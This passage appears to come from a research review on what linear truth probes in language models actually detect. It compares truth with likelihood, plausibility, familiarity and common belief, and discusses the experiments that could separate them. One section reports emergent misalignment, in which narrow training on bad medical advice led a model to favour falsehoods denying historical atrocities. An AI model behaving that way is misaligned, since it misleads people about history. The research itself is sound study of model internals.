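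Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, is more cautious still. He argues that discovering a second mechanism usually gives researchers a reason to suspend judgment about a description and run more experiments, but not to replace it. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons. Researchers found that it depends on one type of receptor in the hippocampus, but not in some other parts of the brain. On Colaço's account, this led them to recheck the description. They then found that different forms had different triggers and strengths, and that stimulation that triggered one form could even prevent another. The case for dividing the phenomenon rested on these later findings. He concludes that a description should change when the expected features fail to appear under the stated conditions, or appear under conditions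 that the description excludes.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both of their shared directions, a new probe could still tell true city statements from false ones. That suggests the model also stores information about the truth of such statements in a second place, which under Colaço's rule is no reason to redescribe the first. The rule applies differently when a probe scores "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Japan", because its output then rises with falsehood, contrary to the description of its target. That description could still be correct only if the model itself is mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that anything that represents truth must be able to misrepresent it. A wrong score therefore counts against describing the target as truth only if there is independent evidence that the model knows the answer, as there is for Paris.

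### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that could match truth, or nearly match it, on a limited set of statements. Sorted by their logical form, they are:

- **True, with a further condition.** The sentence is true and also contains no negation, is in the style of Wikipedia, is easy to verify online, is verifiable at all, is socially acceptable to assert, or is commonly believed.
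- **True, or something else.** The sentence is either true or asserted in textbooks, either true or believed by most Westerners, or either true or ambiguous.
- **Accepted by someone.** The scientific community accepts the sentence, or a particular person X believes it.

The form of a rival description determines which statements can rule it out. To rule out "true and commonly believed", researchers need truths that few people believe. To rule out "true or asserted in textbooks", they need falsehoods that textbooks repeat. To rule out "believed by person X", they can use either a truth that X rejects or a falsehood that X accepts.

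More labeled data helps only if it contains such statements. Suppose a rival property disagrees with the labels on a fraction ε of the statements that researchers might sample. The chance that n random statements include none of these is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose two properties differ on a fraction ε of the kind of statements researchers collect. If ε is 1 percent, a thousand statements will almost certainly include some on which the properties differ. If ε is 0.01 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that they include none. If ε is zero, collecting more statements of the same kind will not help. For example, "true" and "true and contains no negation" never differ on affirmative sentences, so another ten thousand affirmative facts about cities would be useless, but a few negated sentences would be enough to tell the two properties apart.

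For one rival, ε is zero whatever sentences researchers collect. If person X writes the labels, "believed by person X" matches them perfectly, even where X is wrong, because the labels record what X believes. If X defers to scientists, "accepted by the scientific community" also matches them perfectly. To separate scientific acceptance from truth, someone would have to label as true a sentence that scientists reject, and then defend the label. Adding debatable sentences, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example "France is hexagonal", could eliminate more rivals but would make the labels less reliable.

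Bad labels can favor a probe for the wrong target. One of the datasets Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which they note is not clearly true. If enough sentences like this are labeled "true", a probe for common belief will outscore a probe for truth.

Arithmetic statements can separate truth from common belief, provided the model can do the multiplication. For example, a computer can confirm that 48,617 × 73,291 = 3,563,188,547 without relying on anyone's opinion. Most people probably have no belief about this product, and it is unlikely to appear in any textbook. Such statements cannot separate "true" from "true and verifiable", because they are useful only if we can verify them.

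### Tests for a redescription

A good redescription has to explain the old successes as well as the failures. The two-reaction scheme explained the puzzling transplants and also why the two mutants looked alike, since a block at either step leaves the eye without brown pigment. Similarly, redescribing the target as "association" explains why some probes score well on affirmative sentences but give inverted scores when "not" is inserted.

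This test is too easy to be sufficient on its own, because the property "true, except in the sentences that the probe gets wrong" fits any list of results. Relabeling a target after seeing the results is often a milder version of this. If a probe fails on negation, its target might become "true and affirmative", and if it then fails on a novel, "true, affirmative and not in fiction". Each new exception accounts for one failure but doesn't help predict the next. A relabeling can still be worth testing if it leads to a specific prediction, as "true and contains no negation" did for the scores on negated statements.

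So a redescription also has to predict new cases, preferably ones where the old description predicts something else. *Neurospora* gave Beadle and Tatum such cases. For a probe that supposedly tracks association, a simple test is "France is in Paris", which is affirmative and false but links the same two names as "Paris is in France." It should score low if the probe tracks truth and high if the probe tracks association. Another good test is "It is a myth that Paris is in France", which denies a true claim without using "not".

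A prediction counts only if researchers decide how to measure the new property before they look at the probe's output. This is easy for statement-likelihood, because the model computes the probability of each word. It is harder for "what the current speaker would assert", because a prompt may involve a user, an assistant, a narrator and a character. A researcher who chooses the speaker after seeing the output can make the description fit almost any result.

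The remaining test is to intervene. Beadle and Tatum could supply a missing vitamin and watch the mold grow. Researchers can add a direction to a language model's activations, but this can distinguish between rival descriptions only on questions where they predict different answers.

Researchers could test whether a direction represents truth or consensus by adding or subtracting it while a model reads a popular misconception, then asking in one run whether the claim is true and in another whether most people believe it. If the direction represents truth, adding it should mainly change the first answer. If it represents consensus, subtracting it should mainly change the second, making the model say that few people believe the claim. If adding it moves both answers towards "yes", it may just make the model more agreeable, which researchers could check by asking whether the claim is false.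 The logic is the same as in the case of H.M., who lost one ability but kept the other. Even if the model represents the two properties separately, both answers may change, because it might reason from one to the other, for example by inferring that a claim it takes to be true must be widely accepted.

A redescription that passes only the first of these tests is a hypothesis, and the appropriate response is to suspend judgment and run the experiment, as Colaço recommends for discoveries about mechanisms. The description of t_P as association has slightly more support than that, because Schouten and Bloem also found a direction that fits it when they searched without truth labels.

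### What the rival descriptions predict

The table applies five candidate descriptions to six kinds of sentence. "High" means a probe with that target should classify the sentence as true. The first four sentences stand alone and are assumed to come from an honest, reasonably well-informed speaker. The fifth comes from a fantasy story, and the sixth from a conversation in which the model plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat. Likelihood takes the preceding text into account. "Model's belief" means the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently in its ordinary assistant role.

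| Sentence | Truth | Likelihood | Consensus | Model's belief | Current speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth: "Paris is in France." | high | high | high | high | high |
| Obscure truth: "Scandium has the atomic number 21." | high | medium | experts: high; public: no view | high if the model knows it | high if the speaker knows it |
| Popular misconception: "People use only a tenth of their brains." | low | high | experts: low; public: high | low if the model knows better | depends on the speaker |
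| True negation: "Paris is not in Japan." | high | low | high | high | high |
| Truth within fiction: "The Moon is made of glass." | low | high | low | low | high |
| Falsehood in character: "The Earth is flat." | low | high | low | low | high |

All five descriptions give the same result for the familiar true statement, the kind most truth probes were trained on. The true negation distinguishes likelihood from the other four, and the misconception distinguishes public opinion from truth.

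The story and role-play sentences produce identical predictions, and likelihood agrees with the current speaker on both. To distinguish likelihood from agreement with the speaker, researchers could have the flat-Earth character make the same point in very unusual words. This would make the sentence less likely without making the character less willing to assert it. A lying character would help distinguish what the speaker asserts from what he believes.

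Expert consensus matches truth in every row, and so does the model's own belief when the model knows the facts. To separate belief from truth, researchers need statements about which the model is consistently wrong. If a probe tracked the truth on those statements, it would have found information in the activations that the model's answers don't reflect. Expert consensus is harder to separate from truth because labels rely on expert knowledge, although sums that no expert has worked out might help.

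The idea that there is a family of truth-related features has no column because it does not predict a single pattern. Probes trained on different datasets would combine the features in different proportions, so they should give different patterns across the six sentences, even if they all classify "Paris is in France" correctly.

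## The view that probes track how likely a statement is

Developers train language models to predict text, so the models have to compute how probable words are. Among the simple statements that researchers use to train truth probes, true ones are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, at .85 for statements about cities and .95 for Spanish translations. A probe could therefore score very well on these statements by detecting probable text, even if the model had no representation of truth.

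Krestnikov (2026) explains in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* why true sentences can be more likely than false ones even if half of the training texts are wrong. Suppose half of the texts that mention a certain sum give the right answer, and the other half give one of ten wrong answers, each equally often. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so the right answer is ten times as likely as any particular wrong one. Truth datasets usually pair a true statement with one particular false one, so the true statement has the same advantage there.

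### Kinds of likelihood

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In the invented figures below, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001 as a first word and "Surat" a probability of 0.000001. In every sentence, "is" has a probability of 0.1 and "in" has a probability of 0.05.

| Statement | Last word | Whole sentence | Perplexity |
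|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 |
| Paris is in Japan. | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 119 |
| Surat is in India. | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 141 |

The true sentence about Surat is only half as likely as the false one about Paris, because few texts begin with "Surat". A probe that tracked the probability of the whole sentence would do poorly on a mixture of famous and obscure cities. The probability of the last word is a better candidate for what probes track, because in many truth datasets the true and false versions of a statement differ only in that word, and the probe is usually applied to the activation at the full stop that follows.

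Perplexity measures how unexpected the words are on average, so it doesn't penalize a sentence for being long:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given the earlier ones. Researchers use low perplexity as a sign of familiarity, meaning that a text resembles the training data. Plausibility is different because it can depend on what a sentence describes, not just on its wording. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is an unusual sentence, but the fact it states is unsurprising.

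### Marks and Tegmark's control

To test whether their probes merely detected likely text, Marks and Tegmark generated passages of up to 100 tokens with LLaMA-13B, without a prompt. They ended each passage with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, and kept 10,000 passages. One passage with a likely ending describes a market report on knitwear and ends "the latent demand outlook for". One with an unlikely ending comes from a programmer's question and ends "I have installed python 3.7 together".

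Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely endings were accurate on Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. Negated statements are the clearest case, because "France" remains a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability was −.63 for negated city statements and −.89 for negated translations.

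We can roughly convert these correlations into accuracies by assuming that log probabilities follow bell curves with the same spread for true and false statements. A probe that measured log probability perfectly would then classify about 95 percent of city statements correctly, but only 21 percent of their negations. For translations, it would classify almost all the affirmative statements correctly, but only about 3 percent of the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes, trained on the city statements and their negations, were 96 to 99 percent accurate on negated translations, so they cannot be tracking the probability of the words.

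This result depends on the training data. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could be tracking likelihood, and its errors on statements with "not" would look much the same as if it were tracking the association between subject and predicate. The control also doesn't rule out a probe that combines likelihood with other features, as long as something in the activations already corrects for negation.

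### The "likely" direction still changes answers

Marks and Tegmark also ran their intervention on Spanish translations, using the directions from the likely and unlikely passages. In the normalized indirect effects below, 0 means no change in the model's TRUE or FALSE labels and 1 means a complete reversal. The first row gives the effects for a truth direction, for comparison.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
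|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

The mass-mean direction for likely text had a large effect, although it was a poor guide to truth across the datasets as a whole. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the .95 correlation on Spanish translations may be responsible. If the model's label depends partly on how expected a translation is, making a false translation seem more expected would push the label towards TRUE.

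Alternatively, the direction may partly represent truth. A mass-mean direction includes every feature whose average differs between the two groups of passages, and an odd last word can make a passage wrong or senseless as well as improbable. Logistic regression mainly keeps the features that help it classify the passages, and its direction had almost no effect in the 13B model. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because logistic regression directions also had little effect in that model when trained on true and false statements.

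Repeating the intervention on negated translations could help decide between these explanations. If the direction contains truth, the intervention should push the label towards TRUE there too, but if it only makes the two words seem a better match, the label should move towards FALSE, provided that the model has not yet processed "not" at that layer. The current experiment does not rule out that likelihood contributes to the model's labels for simple affirmative statements.

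### Plausible events and probable words

The control used improbable words, so it is weak evidence about implausible events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* and an earlier study of human judgments, *Shades of Zero* (2025), separate the two. *Shades of Zero* used descriptions such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). People rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally likely, close to zero, but could still tell them apart.

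Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions in activations. They took sentences that differed in category, subtracted their activations over the full stop, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each pair of categories. They then used the directions to classify sentences from three other datasets. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probability or better, sometimes by a wide margin. One of the datasets contains pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". (In smaller models, sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.)

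Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how people would classify events. Only 5 percent of people said that someone could clean a cloud. The prediction based on the directions in Gemma-2-9B was 9 percent, while the one based on sentence probability was 57 percent. So models seem to represent how plausible an event is in a way that their sentence probabilities do not capture well.

A truth probe could be using this information. Testing the probe on negated statements would not reveal this, because "Paris is not in Japan" describes a plausible situation. Randomly chosen false statements would not reveal it either, because "Baghdad is in China" is implausible as well as false. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that their classifier accepted any plausible sentence, and that remains a serious possibility. Testing it requires implausible true statements and plausible false ones, on subjects where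 the model can give the correct answer.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

Even if a probe tracks truth, the model may represent truth well only in familiar text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers. They made the texts less familiar by adding typos or stray punctuation, or by rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated the texts and translated them into French and Spanish.

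They trained new probes for each altered dataset and compared the probes' AUROC with the average perplexity of the texts. They analyzed over 2,000 probes in ten models. To check that perplexity was a reasonable measure of familiarity, they used OLMo, a model with public training data. The more often a dataset's six-token sequences occurred in the training data, the lower its perplexity tended to be (a correlation of −.69).

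In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as a slope, with a more negative number meaning a steeper fall. These are the slopes for a small neural-network probe in five of the models:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
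| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Separability declined in most cases, most steeply in the largest Llama model, but barely changed in the Gemma models. A flat slope can mean that a representation is robust or that the probe's accuracy was low to begin with. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of the comparison by size for the second reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decline on MMLU was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly as for all questions, so the questions it got wrong don't explain the decline.

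Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. This conclusion concerns when models represent truth well, and it doesn't imply that probes track familiarity. Typos and stray punctuation made both true and false statements less familiar, but they may also have kept the model from interpreting the statements correctly. Some typos could change the claim itself, since changing one letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq".

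Familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, also doesn't explain some of the results. Translation reduced AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Among MMLU subjects, sociology and US history started with almost the same AUROC (0.80 and 0.81). The history questions had much lower perplexity (6 against 16), yet their slope was steeper (−1.80 against −0.57), perhaps because they were about ten times as long. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, but this is weak evidence about what the probes track, because a probe trained on negated statements could detect likelihood and invert it.

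A more direct test would be to apply the original probe, without retraining, to the altered statements. If it began to classify true statements as false once they contained typos, it would be partly tracking familiarity. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each alteration, which is the right way to measure what information remains but cannot show whether the original probe tracks familiarity.

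*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) varied familiarity using statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some gave locations for fictional cities such as Bikini Bottom, and others used made-up names, such as "Norminsk" in "Jamoates". Across 21 models, the average probability of the final name was highest in true statements, then false, fictional and made-up ones.

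Dies and colleagues then put 100 fictional or made-up statements before a question about a true one. After the made-up statements about cities, the typical model rejected just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted. After the fictional ones, it rejected 17 to 27 percent. When they instead retrained probes with fictional or made-up statements labeled true, the probes rejected less than 2 percent of the true city statements they had accepted before. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added text changes the model's activations, while new labels change only the probe. But it is still a reason not to infer from a model's unstable answers that the probe is equally unstable.

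### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Likelihood might also explain how a truth direction forms, even if the direction doesn't represent likelihood. The toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues is based on this idea and imitates how falsehoods tend to cluster. Each training text gives attributes for two subjects, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest.

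Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 possible attributes. The advantage of marking truth then arises as follows:

1. The model memorizes the usual attribute of each subject.
2. If it ignores whether the first attribute was correct, it always gives the second subject's usual attribute a probability of about 0.99. Each other attribute gets 0.01/512, or about 0.00002.
3. If it notices that the first attribute was wrong, it can infer that the second is random and give every attribute 1/512, or about 0.002. For most false texts, this makes the attribute that actually comes next 100 times more probable.
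4. Keeping track of whether the first attribute was correct therefore reduces the prediction loss.

With a very large number of attributes, the average saving per text is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The trained networks still learned to separate true from false texts when 99 percent were true.

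In the simplest network, true texts produce shorter vectors than false ones, and rescaling the vectors can turn this difference in length into a direction that separates them. In an invented example, a true text gives (1, 0, 0) and a false one gives (1, 1, −1). The first number is the same for all texts, so it cannot separate them, and the positions of the others depend on the words. After the network rescales both vectors to length one, the first number is 1 for the true text and about 0.58 for the false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the first attribute, no linear probe can in general separate true from false texts before this rescaling, but that one can afterwards.

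When all parts of a one-layer network were trained, memorization took fewer than 1,000 batches of 128 texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network became less confident about the second attribute when the first was wrong. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

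Evidence from larger models is less clear. In Llama-3-8B, putting false sentences rather than true ones before a factual statement made the correct completion up to several times less probable (4.55 times in one comparison). Adding the truth direction tended to raise the probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, the phases overlapped. Between training steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24 to 82 percent, while a probe's AUROC for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.80. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling creates the separation in Pythia, and present their mechanism as one possibility among others.

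### Truth or agreement with memory?

The toy model supports the idea that a network can learn a general marker for correct statements, separate from the facts themselves. In this model, "correct" only means usual in the training data, so the marker tracks whether a statement matches the associations the network has memorized. At the first attribute, matching also coincides with having a likely last word, because the memorized attribute is by far the most probable one.

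A longer text, with a false statement followed by a true one, would show whether a probe responds to likelihood or to agreement with the network's memory. After the false statement, the correct attribute for the next subject is no longer likely, but it still matches what the network memorized. To separate agreement with memory from truth, researchers would need training data that is consistently wrong about something.

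Krestnikov's experiments come close to this, although they measure outputs instead of activations. He trained models on 5,000 math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0 percent of the total probability that a model with 86 million parameters gave to it and to every error the error-generating program could have made. Matching the training frequencies would give 50 percent. When the errors followed one consistent rule for each type of problem, the figure was 48.8 percent, so the model had no preference for the truth. Consistency doesn't fully explain the difference, because a different false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, left the correct solution with 55.6 percent. Still, next-word training seems to protect models much less against systematic falsehoods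 than against scattered ones.

### Which versions survive

The simplest version of the likelihood view is that a probe measures the probability of a sentence or its last word. This is wrong for probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements, but it could still be true of probes trained only on affirmative ones. Familiarity affects how well a model separates true from false statements, but Haller and colleagues' results don't show that probes measure familiarity.

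The tests so far don't rule out that probes track plausibility, because plausibility can reverse when a sentence contains "not". They also don't rule out that probes track agreement with memorized associations, if the model checks the claim against what it has memorized and then applies the negation. A probe that tracked such agreement would classify a false statement as true whenever the model had learned the same error from its training data. Many of these would be errors that people commonly make, which brings the likelihood view close to the view that probes track common belief.

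## The view that probes track what people commonly believe

According to the consensus view, truth probes track whether people commonly accept a claim as true. Language models learn from text, which records what people assert, whether or not it is true. The labels used to train probes also come from people. If nearly everyone accepts a claim, most texts on the subject repeat it and most labelers mark it as true. On ordinary facts, "accepted as true" therefore fits the text and the labels as well as "true" does.

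Representing what people commonly believe would help a model predict text, because people repeat common errors in their writing. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on popular misconceptions. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, and larger models tended to be less truthful. Those models are now old, and the result concerns their answers rather than their activations. But models can clearly represent what people think, and some of Farquhar and colleagues' unsupervised probes tracked an invented character's opinion.

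*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that models may well represent truth itself, because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts. This is plausible for texts that report sums, measurements or program output, where people's opinions are of little use for predicting the next word. In most other texts, the writer's beliefs are more useful for prediction than the facts. A model could therefore represent both whether a claim is true and whether people commonly accept it, and a probe could pick up either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) names common belief as something probes might track, but concedes that it is hard to separate from a model's own beliefs.

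### Whose agreement?

"Commonly believed" can refer to popular belief (what most of the public accepts), expert consensus (what most specialists in the subject accept) or labeler agreement (what the data's labelers marked as true). For instance, some people believe that coughing can stop a heart attack, but doctors reject the idea, so the label for that claim depends on whom the researchers ask. *TruthfulQA* gives a source for each of its reference answers, so its labels mostly follow published expertise.

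Other labels are closer to popular belief. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to label 20,000 statements written by a version of GPT-3. The contractors judged how likely a typical person would be to know that a statement was true or false, and could also choose "neither". Two contractors labeled each statement, and they agreed 60.5 percent of the time. In 11.7 percent of cases, one chose "true" and the other "false".

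Marks and Tegmark used part of this collection as one of their harder tests. They kept only statements that the contractors agreed were true or agreed were false, about 54 percent of the total judging by the published percentages, and then removed some true ones to balance the set. A probe does well on this test if it agrees with two people's view of common knowledge.

Popular belief is the least likely of the three targets, because probes also work on facts that most people have no opinion about. Bao and colleagues' probes, for example, transferred to exam questions in 57 subjects. If "popular belief" instead means what people who write about a subject believe, then in specialized subjects it amounts to expert consensus, because those writers are mostly experts.

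### What 95 percent accuracy leaves open

Suppose a test has 1,000 correctly labeled statements, and truth and consensus agree on 950 of them. These are the numbers of statements that three imaginary probes would classify correctly:

| Probe | Of the 950 | Of the other 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth perfectly | 950 | 50 | 100% |
| Tracks consensus perfectly | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Tracks truth, with 5% random errors | about 902 | about 48 | 95% |

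The last two probes have the same accuracy but different targets, and only the 50 statements on which truth and consensus differ can distinguish them. Higher accuracy wouldn't show that a probe tracks truth. A probe with 97 percent accuracy makes 30 errors on the 1,000 statements, and if all 30 are among those 50, it matches consensus on 30 of them and truth on only 20.

Labeling errors can change which probe scores higher. If the labelers share the popular error on k of the 50 statements, a perfect truth probe matches 1,000 − k labels and a perfect consensus probe matches 950 + k. Both probes score 97.5 percent when k is 25, and the consensus probe scores higher when k is above 25.

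A better test would vary truth and acceptance separately. In this invented example, the numbers are a probe's average scores:

| | Most people accept it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False statements | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Truth raises the score by 0.6 in both columns, and acceptance raises it by 0.2 in both rows, so this probe mainly tracks truth but also partly tracks acceptance. Most truth datasets contain only accepted truths and rejected falsehoods, so researchers using one would see a single difference of 0.8 and could not tell how much of it came from truth.

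### Tests on popular misconceptions

The most direct test would run a probe on misconceptions that the model rejects when asked, then compare the probe's scores with survey data on how many people accept each one. If the probe scored widely accepted misconceptions as low as other falsehoods, it could not be mainly tracking popular belief. Few such tests have been published, and the closest substitutes apply probes to TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

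*Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted a truthfulness direction from four ordinary sets of questions, applied it to TruthfulQA and concluded that models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how well do truth probes generalise*, tested more methods, training about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat with eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36 percent of the probes achieved more than 80 percent of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the test data. The post concludes from TruthfulQA results that 94.6 percent of these successful probes measured more than the likelihood of a statement. Many of them still did worse than asking the model a carefully worded question.

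This is evidence against the likelihood view, but weaker evidence about consensus. In the comments, two researchers agree that TruthfulQA may not separate truth from what humans think. One reason is that some people get its questions wrong, but not necessarily most people. Many texts now mention certain myths only to debunk them. A probe for expert consensus would also do well on TruthfulQA, since the reference answers rely on expert sources.

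Some of the reference answers are doubtful too. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some are wrong or outdated, and a commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of a question about which countries work longer hours than Mexico. Scoring the replies adds more errors. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifted a model's activations along directions associated with truth while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. In the "misinformation" category, three of the 12 answers were scored as changing from false to true and two from true to false. One of those three was a reply that the US government "did not hide any harmful policies from the public", although the reference answer is that it hid the Tuskegee syphilis study.

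A probe could also do well by favoring denials, because the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective for heart attacks", while the false answer asserts the myth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which aims to remove such clues from truthfulness tests, includes instructions for writing false answers that contain two negations and one hedge. An example would be "It is not a myth, and probably no exaggeration, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." The instructions warn against simply adding a "not", because "the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" is true.

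### Beliefs that people have abandoned

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses beliefs from the past to vary whether a statement was accepted while keeping its truth fixed. The study covers ten historical figures and five typical characters of an era, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, an AI model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). One of Darwin's era-believed statements is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."

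They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. When the models were not playing a character, falsehoods that people believed in a past era scored nearly the same as falsehoods that people of that era did not believe. In one comparison, the averages were −1.10 for the believed falsehoods, −0.97 for the others, and +0.41 for statements that are true now and were accepted then.

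They also trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003). They conclude that a character's endorsement and truth are distinct properties inside the model.

This result is less striking because both lists contain only falsehoods. The second probe could not use truth to separate them and had to learn some other difference, which may not be past belief. The instructions for the era-believed list specified superseded theories and outdated medical ideas, while those for the era-false list specified a mix that included invented historical events, so a probe could separate the lists partly by their content. But if the truth probe responded strongly to past belief, it would have scored the lists differently, and the two directions would probably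 have overlapped.

The experiment therefore counts against the idea that truth probes respond to anything large numbers of people have asserted. The result is still compatible with probes responding to present-day consensus, since today's experts reject both lists. The instructions defined the era-believed statements as false "by modern scientific/historical consensus". The study also compared truths that people of the era rejected, such as germ theory, with truths they accepted, and found no significant difference. That comparison is weak because the lists did not cover matching topics. It also used layer 30 of Llama, where the truth probe did no better than chance on ordinary statements in a chat.

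The study's main purpose was to find out whether playing a character changes these scores. It induced the characters in four ways:

- **Instructions.** A prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Biographical clues.** Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared before the statement, without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trained on 300 answers in the character's voice.
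- **Character training.** The model trained on responses guided by a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on the character's reflections about itself.

The instructions and the fine-tuning made the models identify as the character almost every time. With 32 clues, Llama did so about half the time.

Scores are on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Qwen, all four methods raised the scores of era-believed statements relative to era-false ones, but only by 0.03 to 0.09. Clues about other characters or unrelated facts did not have this effect. In Llama, fine-tuning raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.05, and character training raised them by about 0.12.

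The biggest change came from models trained on bad medical advice rather than on playing a historical character. Narrow harmful training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama, it raised the scores of false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible by 0.28. Neither popular nor expert opinion had changed, so a probe that measured actual human consensus should have given the same scores. The change is still compatible with a probe that measures the model's own estimate of that consensus.

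The researchers then had the models assert a false claim and challenged them on it. The fine-tuned Llama models defended claims widely believed in the era 14 percent of the time, and the character-trained ones did so 62 percent of the time. The fine-tuned models defended claims with higher probe scores more often, with the rate rising from about 7 percent for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27 percent for claims one standard deviation above it. All of these claims were once widely accepted, so past acceptance doesn't explain the difference.

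The paper's caveat that its probes may track coherence or likelihood matters more here, because era-believed statements are falsehoods that sound plausible. The similar scores for the two lists partly answer this concern, but only if both lists were equally plausible. (How role-play affects a model's default belief is a separate question.)

### Labels and what a model knows

The labels in ordinary truth datasets reflect human knowledge, which may differ from the model's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." A map shows that this is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it. If researchers label such statements anyway, they risk training the probe to reproduce their own choices.

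Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use three categories. A statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it to at least a set threshold, false if the knowledge supports its negation to at least a second threshold, and neither otherwise. If both thresholds are 0.8, and a model's support is 0.4 for the claim about Bissau and 0.6 for its negation, the claim is neither true nor false for that model.

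They tested this idea on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Because they couldn't know exactly what each model had learned, they invented names for the third category, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with a procedure that allowed them to abstain. These classifications reflect neither common belief nor knowledge, because the names were made up for the test.

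Their own probe uses all three categories and every token in the statement. It classified statements more accurately than the two-way probes and transferred better to new subjects. Moving activations along its "true" direction also affected the correct word more than a random word. The standardized difference was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a difference-in-means probe.

They also report that the direction separating true statements from all others is not the opposite of the one separating false statements from all others, and infer that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. However, adding a third category can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and made-up ones (0, −3). Subtracting the average of the other two categories from the true average gives (1.5, 1.5), and doing the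 same for false statements gives (−1.5, 1.5). These directions are at right angles because both also point away from the made-up statements.

Labels also depend on what researchers decide to call true. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how far a probe's boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when that decision changes. They found that labeling statements about made-up things as true moved the boundary more than labeling well-known fiction as true. The shifts were largest for word definitions.

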